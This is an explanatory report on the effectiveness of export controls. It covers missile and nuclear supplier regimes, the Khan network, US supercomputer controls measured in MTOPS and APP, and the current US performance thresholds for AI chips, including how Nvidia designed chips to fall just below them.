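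Pressure on China eventually reduced the supply of missiles. In November 2000, China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and in August 2002 it published its own control list. The Arms Control Association reports that China no longer sells complete missile systems. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members turned it down because Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology. China therefore applies much of the MTCR's list without a vote on it, and its component makers remain a source of supply outside the regime.

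A threat to cut off trade has little effect on a seller such as North Korea, which had less trade to lose than China. North Korea copied the Soviet Scud, sold about 100 missiles to Iran in 1987 and 1988, and later offered the longer-range Nodong. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) quotes unnamed officials as saying that North Korea gave Pakistan plans for the Nodong from 1993. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998. Pakistan was short of hard currency and apparently paid partly in centrifuge technology, which North Korea wanted because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production. Salisbury points out, in a study of the limits of supply-side controls, that sanctions have not stopped North Korea's own missile programme from advancing either.

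### Second-tier suppliers and the Khan network

Chaim Braun and Christopher Chyba called the members of the two nuclear supplier groups, and the firms within them, first-tier suppliers. Second-tier suppliers are the states and firms outside the groups. They feared that developing countries would trade the pieces each lacked, as Pakistan and North Korea had, until those countries no longer needed first-tier suppliers. They wrote that the export control regimes would then become "moot".

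Their main example was the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had worked at a Dutch enrichment plant owned by the European company Urenco, and left for Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers. He directed Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology abroad. His network offered Libya an almost complete enrichment plant and earned about $100 million from it. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components, and traders shipped them through Dubai to hide their destination. A Turkish company bought motors and electrical converters. The network also sold Libya a workable nuclear weapon design.

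In October 2003 the authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto and found parts for several thousand centrifuges. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December. But the authorities had missed the Turkish motors and converters on the same ship, and inspectors found them only when it docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

The network depended on first-tier suppliers more than the term "second-tier" suggests. People or firms from Turkey, Germany, Switzerland and South Africa took part, and all four countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group by 2003. The Malaysian factory hid the work, but Braun and Chyba report that much of the expertise came from European engineers who had served Urenco's suppliers. Without these engineers, the network would have had trouble offering a working plant.

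Alexander Montgomery's *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) similarly objected that the states in these networks depended on a few hubs, such as Pakistan, because they lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Montgomery recommended concentrating on the hubs, using both benefits and credible threats. The Libyan case supports him, since the sales depended heavily on Khan and a few associates. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann found no statistically significant evidence that new nuclear suppliers behave differently from established ones. He studied civilian nuclear assistance, so the result applies more to governments than to smugglers.

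North Korea is the only country to have tested its first nuclear weapon since 2004, and its programme was already well advanced by then. The general breakdown that Braun and Chyba thought possible has not happened.

### Do states need the listed goods?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, doubts that the lists achieve as much as governments claim. He argues that a determined state can make its own centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret British and American studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could restrict.

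Kemp argues that technology was a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary machine tools improved and more countries learned to use them, while the centrifuge design stayed the same. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that 14 countries had built centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, put the number that built enrichment plants without outside help at 13. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons, including security threats and prestige.

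The behaviour of buyers is some evidence against Kemp. Libya paid Khan a great deal, which is odd if uncontrolled parts are good enough. Around 2001, North Korea ordered aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, with shipping papers that named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the recipient. The authorities stopped the shipment in Egypt. According to a summary of a Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion with two specialists in nuclear supply, proliferators rarely develop their programmes alone. But buying a part abroad does not show that a state could not make it, so Kemp could answer that these buyers chose imports for convenience.

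Even if many states could build centrifuges, export controls can affect how long it takes and how much it costs. Pakistan's two designs give a rough idea of the difference. Braun and Chyba put the enrichment needed for one weapon at about 3,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The P-1, which has an aluminium rotor, produces two or three units a year, so a state would need 1,000 to 1,500 of them to make enough uranium for a weapon in a year. The P-2 has twice the capacity, so 500 to 750 would be enough, but its rotor is made of maraging steel, which is on the control lists. A state that can't get the steel can still make the uranium, but it has to build and run about twice as many machines.

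Kemp himself allows that controls can matter for badly organised states. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that weak institutions had held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Delay is especially useful if a government might change its mind. Argentina dropped the Condor II and Libya gave up its centrifuges before either had a working weapon. In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry similarly thinks the missile regime may weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot ultimately prevent it from developing missiles.

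The delay that controls produce is hard to measure. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The same department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These figures are difficult to reconcile, and the department that produced both wanted strict controls.

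The Soviet Union was also slow for internal reasons. It bought or stole a great deal of Western equipment but had trouble putting it to wider use. By the time Soviet engineers finished copying a Western factory, Western firms might have moved on to something better. A buyer can therefore stay behind for decades when a technology keeps improving. But a centrifuge built to a 1960s design is just as useful for making a bomb whenever a state completes it, and Kemp's argument is strongest for goods of this kind.

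### Did fewer countries get the weapons?

Eliza Gheorghe looked for the effect of supplier cooperation in the history of the nuclear trade. She identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the trade with the number of nuclear-armed states. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two did so from 1975 to 1990, after the superpowers had set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. One did so from 1991 to 2014, and South Africa gave up its weapons in the same period.

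A new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period and every eight years in the second, and only one appeared in the 24 years of the third. These rates depend on when India is counted. Gheorghe puts it in the first period because of its 1974 test, but some scholars don't count it from that date because its government called the test a peaceful explosion. If India is counted from the late 1980s, when it probably assembled its first usable weapons, the rate is one every five years in both the first and second periods, and the slowdown begins only in 1991. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing and most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

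Her evidence on sales is more direct. Trade in enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the group began, and the few later sales came with strict safeguards. The regime probably closed that market, but it is less certain how many countries would have used the market to build a bomb.

*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley, 2008) analysed 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. A country became more likely to acquire ballistic missiles as more of its neighbours had them. The Missile Technology Control Regime lowered that probability, but not enough to offset the effect of a neighbour's missiles. The regime existed for only the last eleven of those 31 years, which also included the end of the Cold War, so the statistics can't fully separate the regime's effect from that of the Cold War ending.

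*The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017) instead used a data set of every country's ballistic missiles as of May 2017. It concluded that the regime had slowed the spread of missiles and kept new missile powers to fairly basic types, although some members had undermined it. One would expect this pattern if suppliers outside the regime, such as North Korea, had spare capacity for Scud-type missiles but little better to offer. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, likewise judged that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction had been suppressed "to a remarkable degree", despite the progress of North Korea and Iran.

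Together, these studies suggest that the regimes more likely had a moderate effect than no effect, and the results are clearest where members controlled nearly all the supply. None of the studies can show what would have happened without the regimes.

### Outside sellers, home production and diversion

A control list can fail if a supplier outside the member countries sells the item, the buyer learns to make it, or someone diverts it from a member country.

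Members can offer an outside seller trade or membership, or threaten it with sanctions. They need to know how much the seller could make beyond its existing orders, and what it would lose by offending them. China, which had valuable trade with the United States, slowly changed part of its policy, while North Korea, which lacked such trade, did not.

It is harder to stop a country from making an item itself, because there is no sale for members to refuse. Members can still restrict the machines and knowledge needed to make it. The US Defense Department's Bucy report recommended this approach in 1976, and the United States now applies it to Chinese chipmakers. The control list usually becomes longer as a result. The controls also affect more trade and give members more to disagree about, because machine tools and manufacturing know-how have more civilian uses than a finished weapon part.

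Diversion can happen even when every government is sincere. A trading company may lie about the customer, an employee may copy a design, or an agent may buy through a front company. In the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers worked on acquiring foreign technology, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said the intelligence services had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Members have to find the sale before they can respond with inspections, prosecutions and checks on customers.

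A buyer can also combine these routes, as Pakistan did. Khan took his first designs from the Netherlands, a Chinese company sold magnets to his laboratory, and the laboratory built the centrifuges itself.

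## What happened when computers were controlled by speed?

Computers are the closest precedent for AI chips. From the early 1990s, the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed. American firms sold most of the world's fast machines, so buyers who were refused had few alternatives, and the controls should have had a good chance of working. Yet the government raised the threshold almost a thousandfold in ten years, because ordinary computers kept catching up with it and buyers learned to link cheap machines together.

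### Millions of theoretical operations per second

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began to rate computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was theoretical because exporters calculated it from a machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task. The formula took the highest rate at which a processor could calculate and multiplied it by an allowance for the length of the numbers:

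allowance = 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96)

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds of an operation. A processor that could do 300 million operations a second therefore scored 300 MTOPS if the numbers were 64-bit and 200 MTOPS if they were 32-bit. The rating was composite because it combined the scores of all the processors in a machine.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by the research service of the US Congress, gives the first threshold as 195 MTOPS. At that time it covered a few large, specialised machines, but by 1998 an office computer with a Pentium II processor scored about 400 MTOPS.

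### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, with a different threshold for each.

| Tier | Countries | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | 106 | South Korea, South Africa, Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons buyers |
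| 4 | 7 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | For almost any computer, with a presumption of denial |

Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programmes, membership of supplier regimes, its own export controls, relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions and its licensing history.

In tier 3, the exporter had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. It could ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese university without a licence, but needed one to ship the same machine to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that exporters could struggle to tell civilian from military buyers in China, because some of the information they needed was available only to the government. The Commerce Department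 approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American firms exported 77 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS to China, all without individual licences.

Some machines reached weapons laboratories. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The institute returned it later that year. Russia's nuclear weapons centre at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

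Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, and the Commerce Department had to inspect each machine after delivery. The inspections were of limited use. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but finding out what it was used to calculate would have required an expert and access to its internal records. China allowed no inspections until 1998, and in January 2002 the department still had about 700 to do.

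### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The first two thresholds in this table were general ones. The later figures are for tier 3 countries such as China and Russia.

| Announced | Licence needed above | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military or weapons buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
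| August 2000 | 28,000 | One threshold for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March 2002 |

The last threshold is 974 times the first, which means it doubled roughly every year for ten years. Chips alone did not improve that quickly. If their performance doubled every 18 months, the industry's rule of thumb, they would have become about 100 times faster in ten years. Much of the remaining increase came from computers with more processors.

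Officials based the later thresholds on the computers they expected to be sold in bulk soon. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the threshold at 28,000. The increase to 190,000 reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, because a popular 32-processor server would reach about that speed. This method kept the threshold just above the speed of widely sold computers, regardless of what a foreign army could do with computers below it.

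The government had a list of the computer speeds its own military specialists used for different tasks. They simulated nuclear blasts on computers of roughly 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS and modelled nuclear weapons in three dimensions at 46,000 to 76,000. Processing the signals from some submarine-hunting sonar took more than 120,000. The threshold for China rose above the range for blast simulations in August 2000 and the range for three-dimensional modelling five months later. By 2002 it was well above the minimum listed for the sonar work. However, the list shows only which machines people used, and a patient user could often run a version of the same problem on a slower one.

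### The Stanford studies and the 7,000 MTOPS finding

The 1996 thresholds relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University. Goodman and his colleagues held that effective control of fast computers depended on three premises:

- Some problems that matter greatly to national security cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without fast computers.
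- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- Fast computers have features that make it possible to control them.

There is no reason to have the controls if either of the first two is false, and the controls will fail if the third is false, even if they are desirable.

To find the lowest speed that a government could still control, the Stanford team considered six features of the computers on sale: their power, how easily an owner could upgrade them, their size, the number sold, whether the maker sold them directly or through dealers, and the price of a basic model. A room-sized machine that its maker installs and services is easier to keep track of than a cabinet that dealers sell by the thousand. The team also took into account that about two years after a model came out, its first owners would start to replace it, and the maker might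 lose track of the old machines.

On this basis they judged in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Many American military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. A threshold of 7,000 could therefore cover machines that mattered to the military without requiring officials to control those that were already widespread.

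In a second study, published in 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. They also discussed a proposal to license each computer according to the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to. Under the existing rule, a machine with four processor slots but only one processor counted as slow, even if the buyer could fill the other slots after delivery.

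### Was the evidence good enough?

GAO criticized the 1995 study for offering no data to show that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and for not estimating what it would cost to control them. The study's tests were also vague. For example, the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. GAO also objected that the study did not assess what countries such as China could do with fast computers, although the contract required it. The study therefore gave little support to its premise that countries of concern could use the machines.

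Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary information on foreign military computing. GAO officials told senators in September 1998 that the authors thought their theoretical reasoning on controllability was sufficient. But the authors had no figures for how many machines were in use at each speed, and they conceded that they had not met their own definition of "uncontrollable". The hearing appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

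William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the study at the same hearing, arguing that the market had since developed as the study had forecast. Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers in the range from 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and anyone could order used machines above 2,000 MTOPS online from dealers abroad.

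Reinsch's figures show that the computers were common, but the United States might have been able to prevent this, because American companies and their subsidiaries had made most of them. Senator Thad Cochran asked whether such computers could be widespread abroad only if the United States chose not to control them, and GAO's witness largely agreed. Reinsch's argument about quantity was stronger. The law defined foreign availability partly by whether outside suppliers could provide enough machines to compete with American firms, but a weapons programme might need only five or ten, which it could build at great expense or buy second-hand.

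They also disagreed about whether speed mattered. Reinsch said that engineers had designed the weapons in the American arsenal on computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded in June 1998 that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer, and that Russia had so much data from past tests that faster machines would add relatively little. It found that China had the most to gain, especially if a treaty banned further tests. Speed was therefore most valuable to a country that already had some test data and wanted to improve its weapons by simulation.

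Reinsch also argued that strict controls could weaken the American military, because computer firms earned about half their revenue abroad and spent part of it on research that the Pentagon relied on. That may have been true of exports in general, but China accounted for little of the trade. In 2004, when only computers above 190,000 MTOPS needed a licence, American firms sold China $780 million of computers and components, about 3 per cent of their exports of such goods.

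### Few suppliers, but less and less agreement

The United States and Japan made nearly all the early supercomputers, and in 1984 they agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Even two countries had trouble agreeing on a threshold. In 1993 the United States raised the threshold under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

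There were still few capable suppliers in 1998. GAO found that the American manufacturers' only global competitors were three Japanese companies, two of which had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. One German company had made several sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to the American ones. The best confirmed machines built in China ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and those built in India at about 2,000, and both countries used American technology to build them. Russia was between three and ten years behind the West.

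The suppliers disagreed about what was worth controlling. In 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had inherited CoCom's computer controls, considered lifting controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS. Only the United States and the United Kingdom objected, but this was enough to block the change because decisions required consensus. Three years earlier, the Stanford team had told the American government that such machines could not be controlled. The other members could still approve sales generously while keeping these computers on their control lists.

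### Many slow machines in place of one fast one

Several slow computers can share a job through parallel processing, in which a program divides a calculation into parts and many processors work on them at once. By the late 1990s engineers could build a cluster from ordinary personal computers, network cards and free software.

In 1998, experts were still unsure how far clusters could replace fast machines. The processors in a cluster must exchange results, and the slowest connection can delay the whole cluster. According to the Stanford paper, clustering alone should not determine the thresholds.

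GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that clustering had defeated the speed-based controls. It reported that engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The limit for a single machine sold to China was 28,000. A Chinese buyer could import three computers of 26,000 MTOPS without a licence and link them for a combined theoretical performance of 78,000. Communication between the machines would use up some of that performance, but the buyer could add a fourth computer to compensate.

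Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that linking computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. Clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that people in China and India already knew how to build clusters. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff without a manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, but skilled labour was cheap in both countries. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, now links large numbers of its own AI chips to make up for each chip's lower speed.

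Clusters were unsuitable for calculations that cannot be divided into parts and for battlefield systems that need an answer too quickly to wait for messages between machines. A threshold on single computers could still restrict those uses, but nobody had identified them all or established which were important.

GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system, and most of them did nothing about clusters. The government could control the network equipment that joins the machines, but factories around the world made it, and only some of the most advanced products came from few enough suppliers to control. It could raise the threshold to the speed that clusters had reached, which would be more realistic but would free even faster single machines from control. It could also fit exported computers with monitoring devices, but an owner could tamper with them, and they would not show what the computer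 was being used for.

The Commerce and Defense Departments generally accepted GAO's findings on clusters but rejected its proposal for an expert panel. GAO also criticised the President's reasons for raising the threshold that year. A 1998 law required him to tell Congress whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect American security. His August report covered only 22 of the 172 applications in the second Stanford study and did not assess how any of them would affect security. When the threshold rose to 190,000 in 2002, GAO found that the President's justification again did not meet the law's requirements.

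In January 2001 President Clinton recommended ending the controls on fast computers, but a 1998 law made him keep them. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing that law's requirements.

### A better formula

By 2000, government and industry experts also agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes each second. It left out how fast the processor could fetch data from memory and how fast data moved between the parts of the computer. A processor that spent half its time waiting for data got the same score as an equally fast one that was always busy. In 1997, a group of specialists had found that computers' real performance could differ from their ratings by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen, so two equally capable computers could fall on opposite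 sides of the threshold.

The alternatives to MTOPS also had faults. Counting processors would be simple, but engineers disagreed on what counted as one processor. A standard speed test would measure real work, but the result changed with the operating system, and manufacturers could design machines to do badly on it. Supporters of MTOPS argued that a flawed measure that everyone knew how to calculate was better than none.

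Wassenaar's members adopted a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), in December 2005, and the United States put it into its rules in 2006. APP counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind that most scientific simulation uses. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of these operations per second (teraflops), by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. The machine's APP is the sum of these results, expressed in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT).

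The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A computer built from ordinary processors reached it at a peak of 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine at only 0.83. Vector supercomputers usually had fast memory and got closer to their peak speed on real problems. Each year, manufacturers sold only about 300 of the specialised computers that most worried Pentagon officials, far fewer than the mass-market machines that had exceeded the old thresholds.

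APP ranks single machines better, but it does not solve the problem of clusters, because a buyer can still link computers after delivery. The threshold has also continued to rise, though more slowly, at an average of roughly 25 per cent a year. It now stands at 70 WT, about 93 times its 2006 level. A computer made from ordinary processors can reach 233 teraflops before it crosses the threshold, whereas the world's fastest computer in January 2005 reached 92 teraflops.

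An AI chip can stay well below the APP threshold and still be very fast at AI work, because AI models mostly use numbers shorter than 64 bits. The United States therefore rates AI chips by TPP, which also counts operations on these shorter numbers.

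## How do the United States' thresholds measure an AI chip?

The American control list rates AI chips mainly by peak calculating speed, as earlier lists rated whole computers. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used three other measures: how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, how much silicon it contains and how fast its memory is. Nvidia responded to several of these changes with a new product just below the limits.

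### Total processing performance

The control list defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

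Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. If the results vary by bit length, the exporter must use the highest.

Data sheets often list a second, higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers that the programmer has set to zero. The H100's sparse speed is double its ordinary, or dense, speed. Only the dense speed counts towards TPP. If the sparse speed were used instead, the H100 would score about 31,700.

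Operations on short numbers count for less under TPP than they did under the old formula for computers. A 16-bit operation counts for a quarter as much as a 64-bit one, where the old formula counted it for half. Splitting one 16-bit operation into two 8-bit operations therefore leaves a chip's TPP unchanged.

### Performance density

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, in which the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon. Foundries adopted these transistors about a decade ago and use them for all advanced processors. Memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors don't count, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap dies made with older technology.

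The H100 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Its predecessor, the A100, has a slightly larger die and a TPP of 4,992, for a density of 6.0. Better manufacturing explains only part of the difference, since the H100's performance density is about three times the A100's but it has only about 50 per cent more transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia also redesigned the Tensor Cores to do about twice as many calculations per clock cycle, and the H100 runs at a higher clock speed.

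The density also depends on how the designer divides the chip. AMD's MI325X has eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle memory and connections. All twelve have non-planar transistors, so they all count towards the chip's area, which is roughly 2,400 square millimetres. Its TPP is about 20,900, which gives a density of about 8.7. That is less than half the density of the H100, although the MI325X is faster. If only the eight compute dies counted, its density would be about 23.

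### October 2022: calculating speed and transfer speed

The first version of the rule required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the scale BIS now calls TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory. The A100 scored 4,992 and had connections of 600 gigabytes per second, so both thresholds were at or just below its specifications.

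The transfer speed mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and slow links leave the chips waiting for one another's results. The condition also excluded gaming graphics cards, some of which calculated as fast as an A100 but had no fast links.

Nvidia's chips only had to miss one of the two conditions to avoid the controls, so Nvidia reduced their transfer speed. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, released in 2023, was an H100 with the same reduction. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed with 64-bit numbers, which hurts scientific simulation but makes little difference to AI. The calculation speeds that matter most for AI stayed the same.

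| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

The link speeds in this table are for NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips. The 2022 rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, but the ordinary connection to the server added too little to bring the A800 or H800 up to the threshold of 600 GB/s.

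Programmers could partly overcome the H800's slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, and they scheduled data transfers to overlap with calculation. This took up about 15 per cent of the blocks, whereas Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's speed by about 70 per cent to bring the H800 below 4,800 TPP.

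The 2022 rule was also hard to read. It had four sub-paragraphs for different kinds of calculating circuit, and one commenter complained that only a few specialists could understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rejected that complaint but replaced the sub-paragraphs with two simpler ones, partly to make the calculations easier.

### October 2023: calculating speed and density

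The revised rule dropped the transfer speed threshold. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800, the H800 and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

BIS added performance density because a speed limit alone would have left another way around the rule. If Nvidia had split the H100's design into four chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,950, below the limit, and a buyer could have linked the four to recover most of the original speed. Under the density rule, these smaller chips would still need a licence. They would have the same density as the H100, 19.4, and a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92.

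The rule has a second, lower tier, in paragraph b of entry 3A090. For chips in this tier, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which an exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale instead of applying for a licence. The two tiers together leave the following room for a data-centre chip outside the controls:

| TPP | Density that keeps the chip outside 3A090 | Logic area this requires |
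|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any | Any |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | Below 3.2 | More than 500 mm² at the bottom of the range, 750 mm² at the top |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | Below 1.6 | More than 1,500 mm² at the bottom of the range, 3,000 mm² at the top |
| 4,800 or more | None | – |

A standard lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at a time. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres to stay outside the controls, so its designer would have to join at least two very large dies to make a fairly slow product. The practical limit for a single-die chip is therefore a TPP of 2,400 rather than 4,800.

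Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the density limit falls to 1.6. Its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 that applies in its range. It would also have been legal to export under the 2022 rule because its TPP is below 4,800, even though its links are faster than 600 gigabytes per second.

The density threshold made the H20 wasteful to produce, because a foundry had to make a full-sized advanced die for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's speed. At the H100's density, a TPP of 2,368 would take only about 122 square millimetres of silicon. To keep its density below 3.2, the H20 needed at least 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimetre die as for the H100 and disabled much of its calculating capacity.

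But the rule no longer limited transfer speed and had never limited memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second and faster memory than the H100. Nvidia released two less powerful chips, the L20 and the L2, at about the same time. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,910 and a density of 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, below the 1,600 floor.

### Memory as a separate threshold

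BIS first restricted memory in December 2024. Exporters need a licence for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or its package.

A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, can transfer about 819 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres. Its density is about 6.8, more than three times the threshold. Even the much older HBM2 reaches about 2.8. An ordinary graphics memory chip transfers around 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, for a density of about 0.4. The threshold falls in the wide gap between these two kinds of product, and a manufacturer would find it hard to make a useful stack just below it. It could put an HBM3 stack in a package of more than 400 square millimetres, but it would then lose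 HBM's main advantage, which is that many stacks fit beside the processor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justified the limit by the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024. The rule applies to HBM sold separately but exempts HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese company that could no longer buy an HBM3 stack could therefore still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM3.

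The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, transfer speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments.

As in August 2022, the government imposed the requirement through letters to companies, without rewriting the control list. According to press reports, Intel notified its Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the memory limit, but with a TPP of 2,368, the chip remained outside the thresholds in 3A090.

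### January 2026: a second line

The policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January 2026 left the licence threshold alone and added a second line above it, at a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Only chips below both figures can get case-by-case review. The H200 and the MI325X, the policy's own examples, fall below the line by very different margins:

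| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
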